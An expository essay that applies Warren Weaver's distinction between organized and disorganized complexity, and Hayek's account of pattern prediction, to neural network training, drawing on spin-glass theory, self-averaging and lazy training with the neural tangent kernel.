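# Organized and disorganized complexity in neural network training

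## Weaver's three kinds of problem, and what training a network involves

In the 1940s, the American mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished scientific problems of disorganized complexity from those of organized complexity. A problem of disorganized complexity involves a great many parts that behave erratically as individuals but have orderly averages, which statistics can predict. In a problem of organized complexity, the outcome depends on the relations between the parts, and knowing the averages is not enough to determine it. The economist Friedrich Hayek later used the distinction to make a claim about the limits of prediction.

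The distinction can now also be applied to neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence. Developers train these programs instead of writing their abilities by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, step by step, until the program's errors on a large body of examples become small. Researchers can often forecast how the average error will fall as they build bigger networks, but they have had more trouble forecasting what a network will be able to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

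### From one billiard ball to millions

Weaver spent the 1920s teaching mathematics at the University of Wisconsin, where he published occasional papers, mostly on probability and statistics (Rees, *Warren Weaver*, 1987). In 1932 he moved to the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American philanthropy, to direct its grants in the natural sciences. He persuaded the trustees to turn from the physical sciences towards biology, and he wanted biologists to adopt the methods and instruments of physics. His classification of problems is partly a defence of that choice. He published it in a magazine article in 1948, and a longer version in the Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* as background to the decision he had urged on the trustees a quarter of a century earlier.

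*Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) begins with a single ivory ball rolling on a billiard table. Classical mechanics gives the ball's position as a function of time. Weaver called this a problem of simplicity, meaning one with two variables, or at most three or four. His text for the Rockefeller Foundation has a clearer example. When a gas is held at a fixed temperature, halving its volume roughly doubles its pressure. Weaver conceded that other factors have some influence, but the analysis works because a useful answer can leave them out. By his account, the physical sciences learned to solve such problems between the seventeenth century and 1900, which led to the telephone, the aeroplane and the hydroelectric plant.

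With two or three balls, the mathematics is already surprisingly hard. With ten or fifteen, as in a game of pool, the problem was unmanageable in 1948. Weaver explained that there is no theoretical difficulty, since mechanics covers every collision, but following so many balls in detail takes too much labour.

Weaver then imagined millions of balls on the table, and the problem became easier again. Nobody can trace the history of one chosen ball, but physicists can use statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the irregular motions of its particles, to estimate averages well. They can estimate how many balls hit a given stretch of rail per second, how far a ball travels before another ball hits it, and how many impacts it undergoes per second.

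Weaver generalized from this table to define disorganized complexity. Such a problem has a very large number of variables, each of which behaves erratically or in a way that may be totally unknown. The system as a whole still has orderly, analysable average properties, and the analysis becomes more precise as the number of variables grows. His examples were the motions of atoms and stars, the laws of thermodynamics, and the traffic through a large telephone exchange.

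Weaver's best-known example is the life insurance company. The insurer does not know when any one client will die, but it knows the frequency of deaths among all of them well enough to stay solvent. Weaver paired this example with the billiard table because the two differ in how well the individual event is understood. Physicists have an exact theory of how one ball strikes another, whereas the chain of accidents that kills a healthy man is a mystery. The statistics work in both cases, so the average can be predicted without understanding the parts. It also seems to follow, though Weaver did not say so, that a theory of the parts is not what makes the average predictable, since the method works equally well without one.

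The statistical formulas hold only when the balls' positions and motions are "helter-skelter", in Weaver's phrase, however many balls there are. Suppose, he wrote, that someone arranges the balls in a row parallel to one side rail and starts them all moving at right angles to the row, on precisely parallel paths. They will never collide with each other, and they will never touch two of the four rails. A physicist who applied the formulas would wrongly predict regular impacts on those two rails and an average distance between collisions, even though no balls collide.

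When the balls move in parallel, even a table of a million is a problem of simplicity rather than organized complexity. Each ball moves back and forth between two rails, so working out the motion of one gives the motion of all. The example shows that disorder is a condition separate from size, and that somebody has to check for it before trusting the averages.

### Organized complexity

Two-variable analysis and statistics could not handle a large group of problems that Weaver thought more important for the future than the ones they could. His examples included what makes an evening primrose open when it does, what a gene is and how an organism's genetic constitution expresses itself in the adult, why salt water fails to satisfy thirst, and what the price of wheat depends on. He wrote that such problems involve "a sizable number of factors which are interrelated into an organic whole", and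 he called them problems of organized complexity.

One of Weaver's chemical questions shows most clearly what statistics misses. He asks why one substance can be a poison while another, whose molecules have the same atoms in a mirror-image arrangement, is harmless. The two molecules have the same number of each kind of atom, and every average that ignores the atoms' positions is also the same for both. The substances differ only in how their atoms are arranged, which these counts and averages leave out.

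The price of wheat is a messier case, and Weaver did not work it through. It depends on harvests, the prices of other grains, the cost of shipping and what farmers expect of next year. These factors also affect one another. For example, a farmer who expects a high price sows more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Weaver commented that the variables are interrelated in a complicated way but not in a helter-skelter one. A grain merchant cannot treat the harvest and the price as nearly independent, the way an insurer can treat the deaths of two clients.

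In the Rockefeller Foundation text, Weaver added that the two kinds of thing differ in how much one can learn by studying a part alone. A watchmaker can usefully study a spring taken out of a watch, but a physiologist can learn much less from a heart taken out of a living animal, because so much of what a heart does depends on the rest of the animal.

Weaver defined organized problems more by how their variables are interrelated than by how many there are, though readers easily take the class to be a matter of size. Ross Wirth's introduction to a later reprint, Weaver and Wirth's *Science and Complexity*, describes them as problems in the middle, with a moderate number of variables and with interrelationships that neither statistics nor a simple formula can capture. The first half of that description follows Weaver, who spoke of a "middle region" between two variables and an astronomical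 number. But he immediately denied that the moderate number was what mattered. In the longer Rockefeller Foundation version, he wrote more bluntly that the fact that the variables are all interrelated is "much more important than the mere number of variables".

The correction is essential for neural networks, because counting their variables would not settle which kind of problem they pose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of modern systems at hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. That is far more than the two billion variables Weaver used to illustrate the reach of statistical methods, but only roughly one ten-billionth of the number of atoms in a pinch of salt, his yardstick for a truly large number.

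Weaver classified problems rather than systems. He never stated this as a rule, and he sometimes wrote loosely of disorganized "situations", but his examples make sense only if one system can pose problems of more than one kind. In the 1948 essay, the fundamental laws of heredity, which concern how often traits recur among offspring, belong with the successes of statistics, while the question of how a gene shapes an adult body belongs to organized complexity. In the Rockefeller Foundation text, the pressure of a gas as a function of its volume is a two-variable problem, while the laws of thermodynamics, which govern the same gas, come from statistics. He also remarked there that the life sciences contain many problems of the two simpler kinds. To classify a system as organized or disorganized, one therefore has to say which of its properties one wants to predict.

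Weaver wrote that science had to learn to deal with organized complexity over the next fifty years, that is, by 1998, and he expected it to succeed. He placed his hopes in electronic computers and mixed teams, both products of the war. Computers would do calculations that had been too long to attempt, and would encourage people to invent new methods. Mixed teams would supply the range of knowledge. During the war, groups of mathematicians, physicists and engineers had worked with physiologists, psychologists and others on questions such as whether an Atlantic convoy should be large or small, and whether it should zigzag or dash in a straight line. Their answers were useful, but they are rather thin evidence about the whole of biology and economics. Looking back almost sixty years later in Weaver and Wirth, Wirth was surprised that the study of complexity had not got further, though he remained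 hopeful for the same reasons as Weaver. Computers did grow as Weaver foresaw, and people have used them to build neural networks, whose own workings now need explaining.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text in numerical form, and passes it through successive layers of simple units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies every signal it receives by a weight, a number that represents the strength of that connection. It then adds up the results and sends on a signal that depends on the total. Developers choose the architecture, meaning the layout of layers and connections, and training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training the layers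 come to respond to features that nobody specified. In a network for images, early layers may pick out edges, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects.

Simon and colleagues list what goes into training: an architecture, a body of data, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule is some version of gradient descent, which in its plainest form reads

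θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights together, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far they move.

A network with one weight illustrates the rule. Its output is the weight w times the input x, and its data consist of one example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. The loss is the squared error. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The loss is now 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w arbitrarily close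 to 3. Training a large network repeats this process for hundreds of billions of weights at once, but the slope for each weight generally depends on the current values of the others, and in practice each step uses only a small random batch of the data.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained on text, and its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people were surprised when such a simple task produced networks that could write code and recall facts. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. One can think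 of this loss as surprise. Researchers report the mean loss over a very large number of tokens, so two networks can have the same reported loss even if they do badly on different tokens.

A network's weights are random before training begins. Software typically draws each one independently from a bell curve centred on zero. If they all started equal, the neurons within a layer would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. The order of the training data is also random. The computer generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same starting weights and the same order of data. A run is one complete training of a network. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same training procedure but end with different weights.

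Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical system. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalize the others. In one common form, the reward depends on people's preferences; in another, used for mathematics and program code, it depends on whether the answer is verifiably correct.

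The loss that falls so regularly is the pretraining loss, but reinforcement learning has a different objective. It trains the model to earn a reward, and an answer that earns a high reward need not be the most likely continuation of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Even a perfect forecast of the pretraining loss would therefore leave out an increasingly important part of the process.

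Before training, a network's weights are independent random draws, disorganized like the balls on Weaver's crowded table. The updates begin to change this, because the direction each weight moves depends on the values of the others. Krakauer and colleagues draw a general contrast based on this kind of difference. They say that physics and chemistry mostly deal with large collections of identical or nearly identical parts that follow simple rules, whereas in organisms, brains, economies and language models, evolution or learning has adapted the components individually, and much of the structure comes from a complicated environment. They allow that such adapted systems can have coarse overall properties that one can describe without the details.

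Simon and colleagues put more weight on those overall properties. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient at every step of training. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the parts interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways. They consider a theory that follows individual weights in a working system nearly hopeless, so they look for laws of aggregate quantities, with the ideal gas law as one precedent. This is compatible with the view of Krakauer and colleagues as long as one sorts problems, as Weaver did. A network's average error might be a matter for statistics while the arrangement of its weights determines what it can do.

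A network's average error, or loss, falls predictably as the network grows, along fitted curves that researchers call scaling laws. Taken by itself, the relation between loss and size looks like a two-variable problem, like the relation between a gas's pressure and volume. The gas follows a simple law because its molecules move in disorder. Does the loss follow its curve for a similar reason, which would make training a case of disorganized complexity? If so, does that tell us anything about what the network learns?

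## Hayek's account of what statistics cannot predict

We may be able to predict a network's average loss without being able to predict what the network can do. Friedrich Hayek gave a general reason to expect this. He argued that statistics can predict how a system behaves when the connections between its parts do not matter, and that it fails when the outcome depends on them. His main subject was the economy, but he meant the argument to apply to organisms, minds and societies too.

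In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), Hayek sharply distinguished the methods of the natural sciences from those of the social sciences. Lewis and Lewin (2015), in *Orders, Orders, Everywhere … On Hayek's The Market and other Orders*, report that objections from Weaver, the philosopher Ernest Nagel and others led him to revise this distinction. From the mid-1950s he instead separated sciences of relatively simple phenomena from sciences of relatively complex ones. He developed this idea in his essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) and returned to it in his Nobel lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). In the lecture, he credited Weaver with the distinction between organized and disorganized complexity (Hayek wrote "unorganized") and said it ought to be much more widely understood.

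### How many elements a pattern needs

In his 1964 essay, Hayek measured the complexity of a kind of pattern by the smallest number of elements an instance must have to show all the features typical of that kind. Competition, an example from the Nobel lecture, produces its characteristic results only among a fairly large number of people. One buyer and one seller can bargain, but they have no rivals to compete with.

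Hayek also expressed the measure as the fewest distinct variables a formula or model needs to reproduce the pattern. He treated the two versions as equivalent, but they give different results for a gas. A gas needs an enormous number of molecules to have a steady pressure, but the law relating its pressure to its volume needs only two variables.

Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, finds a similar tension in Hayek's work. Hayek sometimes defined complexity by the number of variables and sometimes by how they are connected, and Fiori argues that he usually favored the number. As late as 1982 Hayek wrote that the degree of complexity "is measured by the number of variables that an explanatory theory must contain". But Weaver's disorganized problems also have very many variables, so counting variables cannot distinguish them from organized ones.

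The objection works against a count of parts but is weaker against a count of the variables in the theory, because statistics reduces the number of variables. A physicist who averages over the molecules of a gas no longer needs a variable for each one, and Hayek described statistical technique as a way to reduce a very large number of separate entities to a few. On this reading, a theory with few variables can describe a disorganized system after averaging, while averaging over an organized system loses information needed for prediction. The connections between the parts of an organized system explain why the number of variables stays high.

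Fiori's other objection comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who held that the complexity of a structure depends on how one describes it. Physicists once considered atoms elementary particles, but to a nuclear physicist they are complex systems, while an astronomer can sometimes treat a whole galaxy as a single unit. An object therefore has no single number of variables. A model of a neural network's average loss might need only two or three variables, even if a model of how the same network adds two numbers needed thousands.

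### The same parts, connected differently

In his Nobel lecture, Hayek defined organized complexity by what determines a structure's character. That character depends on the properties of the elements and on how often each kind occurs, but "also on the manner in which the individual elements are connected with each other". The definition does not specify a number of elements.

A lamp with two switches shows the difference. In one circuit, the switches are in series, so the lamp lights only if both are closed. In another, they are on parallel branches, so closing either one lights the lamp. If each switch is closed half the time, independently of the other, the first lamp is lit a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time. Nobody could work out either figure from just a list of the parts and how often each switch is closed, because these are the same for both circuits.

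Hayek wrote in 1964 that statistics deals with large numbers by eliminating complexity. It treats the elements it counts "as if they were not systematically connected", and replaces information about each element with information about how often different properties occur. This is harmless unless the result depends on the positions of the elements, in which case the investigator needs information that was discarded before the calculation started.

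This is a fair account of simple frequencies but not of everything statisticians do. They also measure dependence between variables, and an investigator could record how often each combination of elements occurs instead of counting the elements separately. But ten elements with two positions each can be arranged in 1,024 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. Unless the investigator already has some idea which connections matter, there will be far too few observations to cover the combinations. Hayek's argument is therefore better read as a claim about how much data one would need than about what statistics can express.

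### Computers found in nature

Hayek allowed that statistics can still help when an investigator has many complex structures of the same kind and treats each whole structure, rather than its parts, as a member of the population. A biologist can count how often two traits occur together in the animals of one species without knowing how either trait develops. Hayek thought that such information could be scientifically significant, and he extended the point to languages and economic systems. He required that the investigator have some independent way of recognizing structures of that kind.

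He then used a thought experiment to argue that even here statistics contributes little to explanation. He supposed that computers were natural objects, found in large numbers, and that people wanted to predict their behavior. Investigators could feed in inputs, record the outputs and look for correlations, but he thought no amount of such information would bring them any closer to their aim. They would need the mathematical knowledge built into the computers, that is, the theory that determines their structure. He added that many scientists were studying organisms in the same way, with less hope of success because organisms are much more complex.

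*Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, draws a more constructive lesson from the example. Someone who knows the code that the computers run would use statistics to test different hypotheses, and would describe the machines in terms of algorithms instead of electrons. On this view, theory and statistics work together because the investigator uses the theory to decide what to count.

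Hayek's conclusion that no amount of observation would help holds only when observations can cover no more than a minute fraction of the possible cases. If a machine multiplies two one-digit numbers and keeps no memory of earlier inputs, there are only 100 possible inputs, and an investigator who has tried them all can predict every output from a table, without any theory. With two ten-digit numbers, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and recording a million of them every second would take some 2.6 million years. Observations would cover an even smaller fraction of the cases if the machine's output also depended on its earlier inputs.

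A patient investigator could learn something even about the larger machine. The last digit of the output depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, so 100 well-chosen observations are enough to predict it. The investigator might then guess that the machine multiplies. This guess is a theory, as Hayek could reply, but it came from inputs and outputs. It also doesn't specify how the machine is built, because two computers can multiply by different internal methods and give identical answers. Predicting the outputs requires knowing the rule the machine follows, which is less than the full theory of its structure that Hayek demanded.

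The guess could still be wrong in a way that observation would be unlikely to reveal. Suppose one machine multiplies correctly except for a single pair of ten-digit numbers, for which it returns zero. A million inputs chosen at random would have about one chance in 80 trillion of including that pair. Someone who could read the program might find the exception in an afternoon. Hayek's case for knowing the structure seems hardest to answer here, because correlations are poor evidence about inputs unlike any the investigator has tried.

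 Put plainly, Hayek's argument is strongest for rare and unfamiliar inputs.

Hayek's argument is much weaker if the investigator wants a frequency. If the machine multiplies pairs of whole numbers chosen at random, three quarters of its answers will be even. A sample of 10,000 answers will usually give that share to within one percentage point, and the precision depends on the size of the sample, not on how complicated the machine is. The figure holds only while the inputs come from the same source. If users start entering only odd numbers, the share of even answers drops to zero, and an investigator who knew only the old frequency could not have predicted the change.

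Neural networks are a reason to doubt Hayek's claim that "no amount" of information about correlations would let us predict a complex structure's outputs. Training fits a function to examples, and a network can learn to label photographs correctly without anyone supplying a theory of how to recognize a face. But its success on new photographs depends on how closely they resemble the old ones, and the network is itself a second structure that its developers cannot explain.

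Hayek's exception therefore deserves more weight than he gave it. Weaver's life insurer relies on it. A human body is highly organized, but the insurer counts whole clients, so the organization inside each one doesn't make the average across them less reliable. Similarly, a developer could train a small network a hundred times with different seeds and count how many runs learn to add. If forty do, roughly forty of the next hundred probably will too, even if nobody knows why. The developer couldn't tell from the count which runs will succeed or how they do it. A developer that trains its largest model only once has no other runs of that model to count, so it can't estimate a success rate this way.

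Hayek did not specify how independent the members of such a population have to be. One epidemic can ruin an insurer whose clients all live in the same town, even though every client is a whole structure of the same kind.

### Pattern prediction

Hayek thought that science could still make "pattern predictions" where statistics fails and the particular facts are missing. These predictions describe the general kind of structure that will form, but not its details. His example in the Nobel lecture is a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of move to expect. To predict the result, the spectator would also need to know the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment.

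Hayek cared most about the case of the market. Economists can describe the conditions under which prices will balance supply and demand, but they cannot calculate the prices, because these depend on what every buyer and seller knows about their own circumstances, and no observer can collect all that knowledge. Hayek compared this kind of theory to algebra, where an equation defines a class of patterns and replacing the letters with numbers gives a particular one.

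A much simplified market for wheat shows what the algebra can do by itself. Let p be the price, let buyers want a − bp tonnes, and let farmers offer c + dp tonnes, with b and d both positive. The two amounts are equal when

p = (a − c) / (b + d).

An economist who knows none of the four numbers can still predict that a rise in demand, meaning a larger a, will raise both the price and the amount sold. This is a pattern prediction, and it could turn out to be false. But the economist can't predict how much the price will rise without knowing b and d. Each extra tonne of demand adds 1/(b + d) to the price, which is one third if b is 2 and d is 1, but one ninth if b is 5 and d is 4.

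Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* discusses a consequence for scientific laws that Hayek drew in a postscript to later versions of the essay. One can hold all but two variables in a complex structure constant and call the relation between those two a law, but that law changes whenever any of the other variables does. In the wheat market, the relation between demand and price is such a law, since it holds only while b and d stay constant. A curve relating a network's loss to its size could be similarly limited, if it holds for one architecture and one dataset and shifts when either changes.

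### Missing facts and missing theory

Someone who makes a pattern prediction assumes that the theory is complete and only the data are missing. Scheall calls this lack of data the data problem. He argues that Hayek's own account also implies a separate theory problem, in which gaps in the theory would prevent a precise prediction even with complete data.

The lamp example shows the difference between a data problem and a theory problem. An electrician who has the wiring diagram but cannot see the switches lacks data. If both switches are on one wire, the electrician can predict that a lit lamp means both are closed, but not whether the lamp is lit now. Someone who can see both switches but has no diagram lacks the theory. When one switch is open and the other closed, the lamp is dark if the switches are on one wire and lit if they are on parallel wires, so this person cannot work out whether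 it is lit by examining the switches more closely.

Scheall makes this into a rough scale. A complete theory with complete data gives a precise prediction. A complete theory without data gives a pattern prediction. If the theory also lacks some of its variables, it gives a partial pattern prediction, which leaves out some of the pattern. Below a certain minimum, the theory predicts nothing. Some variables matter more than others, so one cannot rank two theories by counting what each leaves out. One also cannot say in general whether a complete theory without data ranks above an incomplete theory with all of its data. For Scheall, a complete theory must also include how the variables connect with one another and with the environment, and how far those connections can change before a different order replaces the existing one.

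In his Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that the main difficulty was finding out the particular facts, not formulating theories. He thought that once all those facts were known, it "should be easy enough" to derive a prediction with a modern computer. But he believed science could do little to help find them out, and that the problem was sometimes insoluble.

Weaver, unlike Hayek, had thought the difficulty lay in the labour of calculation, so he expected a great deal from computers. He acknowledged that scientists had often been unable to identify or measure the important quantities in living things, but he added "up to the moment", and he wrote that cancer researchers at last had some tools to dig with. Hayek agreed that computers would handle the calculation, but he did not believe they would supply facts scattered among millions of people, many of which nobody had ever written down.

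Both men may have made the calculation sound too easy. According to the introduction to the reprinted essay, Hayek finished it in 1961, two years before the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the paper that started chaos theory. Lorenz found that in some systems, two almost identical starting points end up far apart after a limited time. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after about thirty steps. Calculating the path of such a system may therefore require facts more precise than any instrument can measure. Chaos theorists responded much as Hayek would have advised, by predicting the conditions under which a system becomes chaotic instead of the exact path it will take.

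Hayek's pessimism depends on there being facts that nobody can collect. This is less obviously a problem for a neural network, because its developers can read every weight. Scheall's theory problem remains even when all the facts are available. A person can know every weight in a network and still not know which connections produce a given answer, just as someone can see both switches and not know whether the lamp will light.

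## When averages are predictable, and whether a network's weights meet the condition

To explain how a network produced a particular answer, an investigator has to find out which connections matter, but this may not be necessary for predicting an average if the parts are disordered enough. Weaver's condition was that the balls on his table move "helter-skelter". Probability theory can replace this phrase with a number, the correlation between the parts.

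### How much correlation an average can tolerate

The variance of a quantity measures how widely it scatters around its expected value. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a deviation. Correlation measures how closely two quantities deviate together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Take N quantities, each with variance s², and suppose that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of N terms of size s², one for each quantity, and N(N − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. The mean is the sum divided by N, which divides the variance by N²:

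variance of the mean = s² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r].

As N grows, 1/N shrinks to nothing, but the part that contains r does not.

Suppose there are a million quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they are uncorrelated, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.001. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.1, a hundred times larger. Distinguishing a correlation that weak from zero in a single pair would take about 40,000 observations. Adding more quantities does little to reduce the variation. The mean of a hundred of them has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the mean of a million still has one of 0.10. Similarly, an insurer whose clients all live in one town can't solve the problem of epidemics by selling more policies there.

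An average can stay predictable despite strong correlations if each quantity is correlated with only a few others. Suppose each of the million quantities has a correlation of 0.5 with ten others and none with the rest. The standard deviation of the mean is then about 0.0024, and it keeps falling as the number of quantities grows. When correlations differ from pair to pair, r in the formula is their average over all pairs, which here is about five in a million. Gas molecules collide constantly, but the pressure stays steady because each collision involves only two of an enormous number of molecules.

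In Weaver's counterexample, the balls move on parallel paths, so the correlation between them is 1 and the average position of a million balls varies as much as the position of a single ball. A physicist can still predict the average, because the shared motion follows a known law. A shared cause makes an average uncertain only if the cause itself is uncertain. For example, an insurer can easily plan for all its clients getting a year older each year.

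The formula covers plain averages, but a network's loss is a complicated function of its weights. A more general theorem applies to any quantity that depends smoothly on many independent variables, and not too much on any one of them. Such a quantity is nearly constant. Independence is not enough if a single variable can have too much influence. Someone who tosses a million fair coins can predict the share of heads to within a fraction of a percentage point, but can't predict whether the number of heads will be odd or even, because any single coin can change that.

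Small pairwise correlations are a reason to trust an average, but they do not show that a system lacks organization or that the arrangement of its parts does not matter. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch at each end can be wired so that it is lit when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the lamp's state has no correlation with either switch, yet the two switches together determine it completely.

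### Self-averaging and spin glasses

Physicists who study disordered materials are in much the same position as a developer who trains a large model only once, since no two samples have their atoms in the same places. They call a property self-averaging if its relative variation between random samples vanishes as the samples grow. For a property X of a system with N parts, the condition is

(average of X² − (average of X)²) / (average of X)² → 0 as N → ∞,

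where the averages run over all the random samples. One large sample can then stand for all of them. Sherrington (1998), in *Spin Glasses*, remarks that physicists' intuition from ordinary statistical mechanics leads them to expect this of anything they can observe. Spin glasses are the standard case in which some quantities violate the expectation.

A spin glass is a magnet with random interactions, for example a metal with a few magnetic atoms scattered through it. In the simplest models, each atom is a spin with the value +1 or −1, and each pair interacts through a random number called the coupling. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. The couplings often conflict. If they favour equal spins for A and B and for B and C, but opposite spins for A and C, no arrangement of the three spins satisfies all three couplings. Physicists call this frustration,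 and it can leave a large sample with many very different arrangements that satisfy the couplings about equally well.

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every spin interacts with every other. The energy of an arrangement is

H = −(1/√N) Σ Jᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼ,

where σᵢ is the value of spin i, the sum runs over all pairs, and each coupling Jᵢⱼ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Physicists describe such a model as mean-field, because no spin has particular neighbours and each responds to the combined influence of all the others.

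The free energy of the model is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and it determines the bulk properties that researchers would measure in a laboratory. *Equilibrium statistical mechanics of frustrated spin glasses*, a survey of mathematical results, includes a theorem that the variance of the free energy per spin between samples goes to zero at every temperature as the number of spins grows. Two large samples with completely different couplings therefore have almost the same free energy per spin.

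To compare two arrangements of the spins in one sample, physicists multiply them spin by spin and average the products. This average, called the overlap, is 1 if the arrangements are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0.4 if they agree on 70 spins out of 100. At high temperature, two arrangements drawn at random from the same large sample have an overlap close to zero, but *The Order of Free Energy Fluctuations in the Critical Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model Revisited* (2026) notes that the overlap does not vanish at low temperature. The usual explanation is that a cold sample has many distinct stable states. Each pair of states has its own overlap, so the sample has a distribution of overlaps.

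This distribution does not self-average. According to Newman and Stein (2003), in *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses*, drawing a new set of couplings changes the values and weights of nearly all the overlaps, however large the sample is. *Some Exact Results on the Ultrametric Overlap Distribution* describes a proof by contradiction for a related quantity. Pastur and Shcherbina showed that if a suitable measure of the spins' order were self-averaging, the model would have the solution that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick first proposed. At low temperature that solution has a negative entropy. This is impossible because the entropy is the logarithm of a number of arrangements, which is always at least one.

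One system can therefore be predictable in one quantity and unpredictable in another. Knowing the free energy of a spin glass precisely would not tell a physicist which states a particular sample has or how similar they are. Making the sample bigger does not help either. Newman and Stein give a heuristic argument that, as one adds spins to a cold sample, the tendency of any two given spins to align keeps changing, even though the free energy per spin settles to a fixed value.

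This model is an extreme case. Physicists cannot measure the overlap distribution directly in a laboratory, and the quantities they do measure in spin glasses remain self-averaging. In real materials, atoms interact mainly with their neighbors, and physicists disagree about whether such materials have many states or one pair of mirror images. Newman and Stein argue that the mean-field picture largely fails for these materials. The model shows that the two kinds of quantity can coexist in one system, but not that they usually do.

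### From spins to weights

Physicists began applying these methods to neural networks in the 1980s. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020) matches the weights to the spins, the error on the training data to the energy, and the data, which stay fixed while the weights change, to the random couplings.

In the simplest networks, an overlap can determine the average error. Suppose a single neuron, the student, outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no otherwise. A second neuron of the same kind, the teacher, labels random examples for the student to learn from. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the two neurons disagree on a share of new inputs equal to the angle between their lists of weights divided by 180 degrees. When both lists are scaled to a standard length, their overlap is the cosine of that angle. An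 overlap of 0 therefore means 50% errors, 0.9 means about 14%, and 0.99 means about 4.5%, however many weights the neurons have.

Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, report a proof that the simple solution, in which the overlap settles at a single value, is correct for a student that makes ideal use of its examples. So an overlap can be reliable in one system even though its counterpart in a spin glass is not, and physicists have to check each system separately. The student's error is also still predictable after its weights have become organized, in the sense that they match the teacher's. But the method does not yet cover the networks that people use. Gabrié and colleagues write that it apparently falls short for deep networks in general, and that even extending it to several wide layers is a major challenge.

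### The untrained network

Before training, the weights satisfy the condition because the software draws each one independently. A neuron in a wide layer adds up many signals, each multiplied by its own random weight. With 10,000 incoming signals of about size 1 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, so signals stay roughly the same size from one layer to the next. If the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the total would be about a hundred times larger than the signals. Developers therefore divide the starting weights by the square root of the number of incoming signals.

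For networks of this kind, the variance of the weights and the variance of the biases (constants that neurons add to their sums) are enough to predict how signals travel. Bahri and colleagues describe two regimes. If the weights are small relative to the biases, two similar inputs become more alike with each layer. If the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow exponentially and the network is chaotic. A theorist can calculate the boundary between the regimes from the two variances, without examining individual weights.

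Even in an untrained network, not everything is predictable. The answer it gives to one particular picture still depends on the seed.

### Training that barely moves the weights

Training breaks the weights' independence, because every weight moves in response to the same errors. The result can still be predictable. Simon and colleagues describe research on networks with the standard starting weights and infinitely wide layers. Training changed each weight and the signals inside the network by a negligible amount, but it still changed the network's output a great deal.

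The same arithmetic applies to a network's output as to an average. Suppose the output adds up the signals of a million neurons, each multiplied by 0.001, which is one over the square root of their number. At the start, the signals have a typical size of 1 and random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the output has a typical size of about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. Now suppose training shifts each signal by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output. These shifts don't cancel, so the output rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. Shifting every signal by a tenth of a percent of its typical size therefore changes the output by about as much as its typical starting size.

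Researchers call this kind of training lazy. Because the weights move so little, the output is very nearly a linear function of their movements, and mathematicians can solve the whole course of training. For two inputs x and x′, they calculate

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output and the gradients, taken at the starting weights, list how sensitive the output is to each weight. This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In a network with a single weight and the output wx, it is simply the product xx′. If a step on the input 2 raises w by 0.8, the output for the input 3 rises by 2.4 and the output for the input 6 by 4.8.

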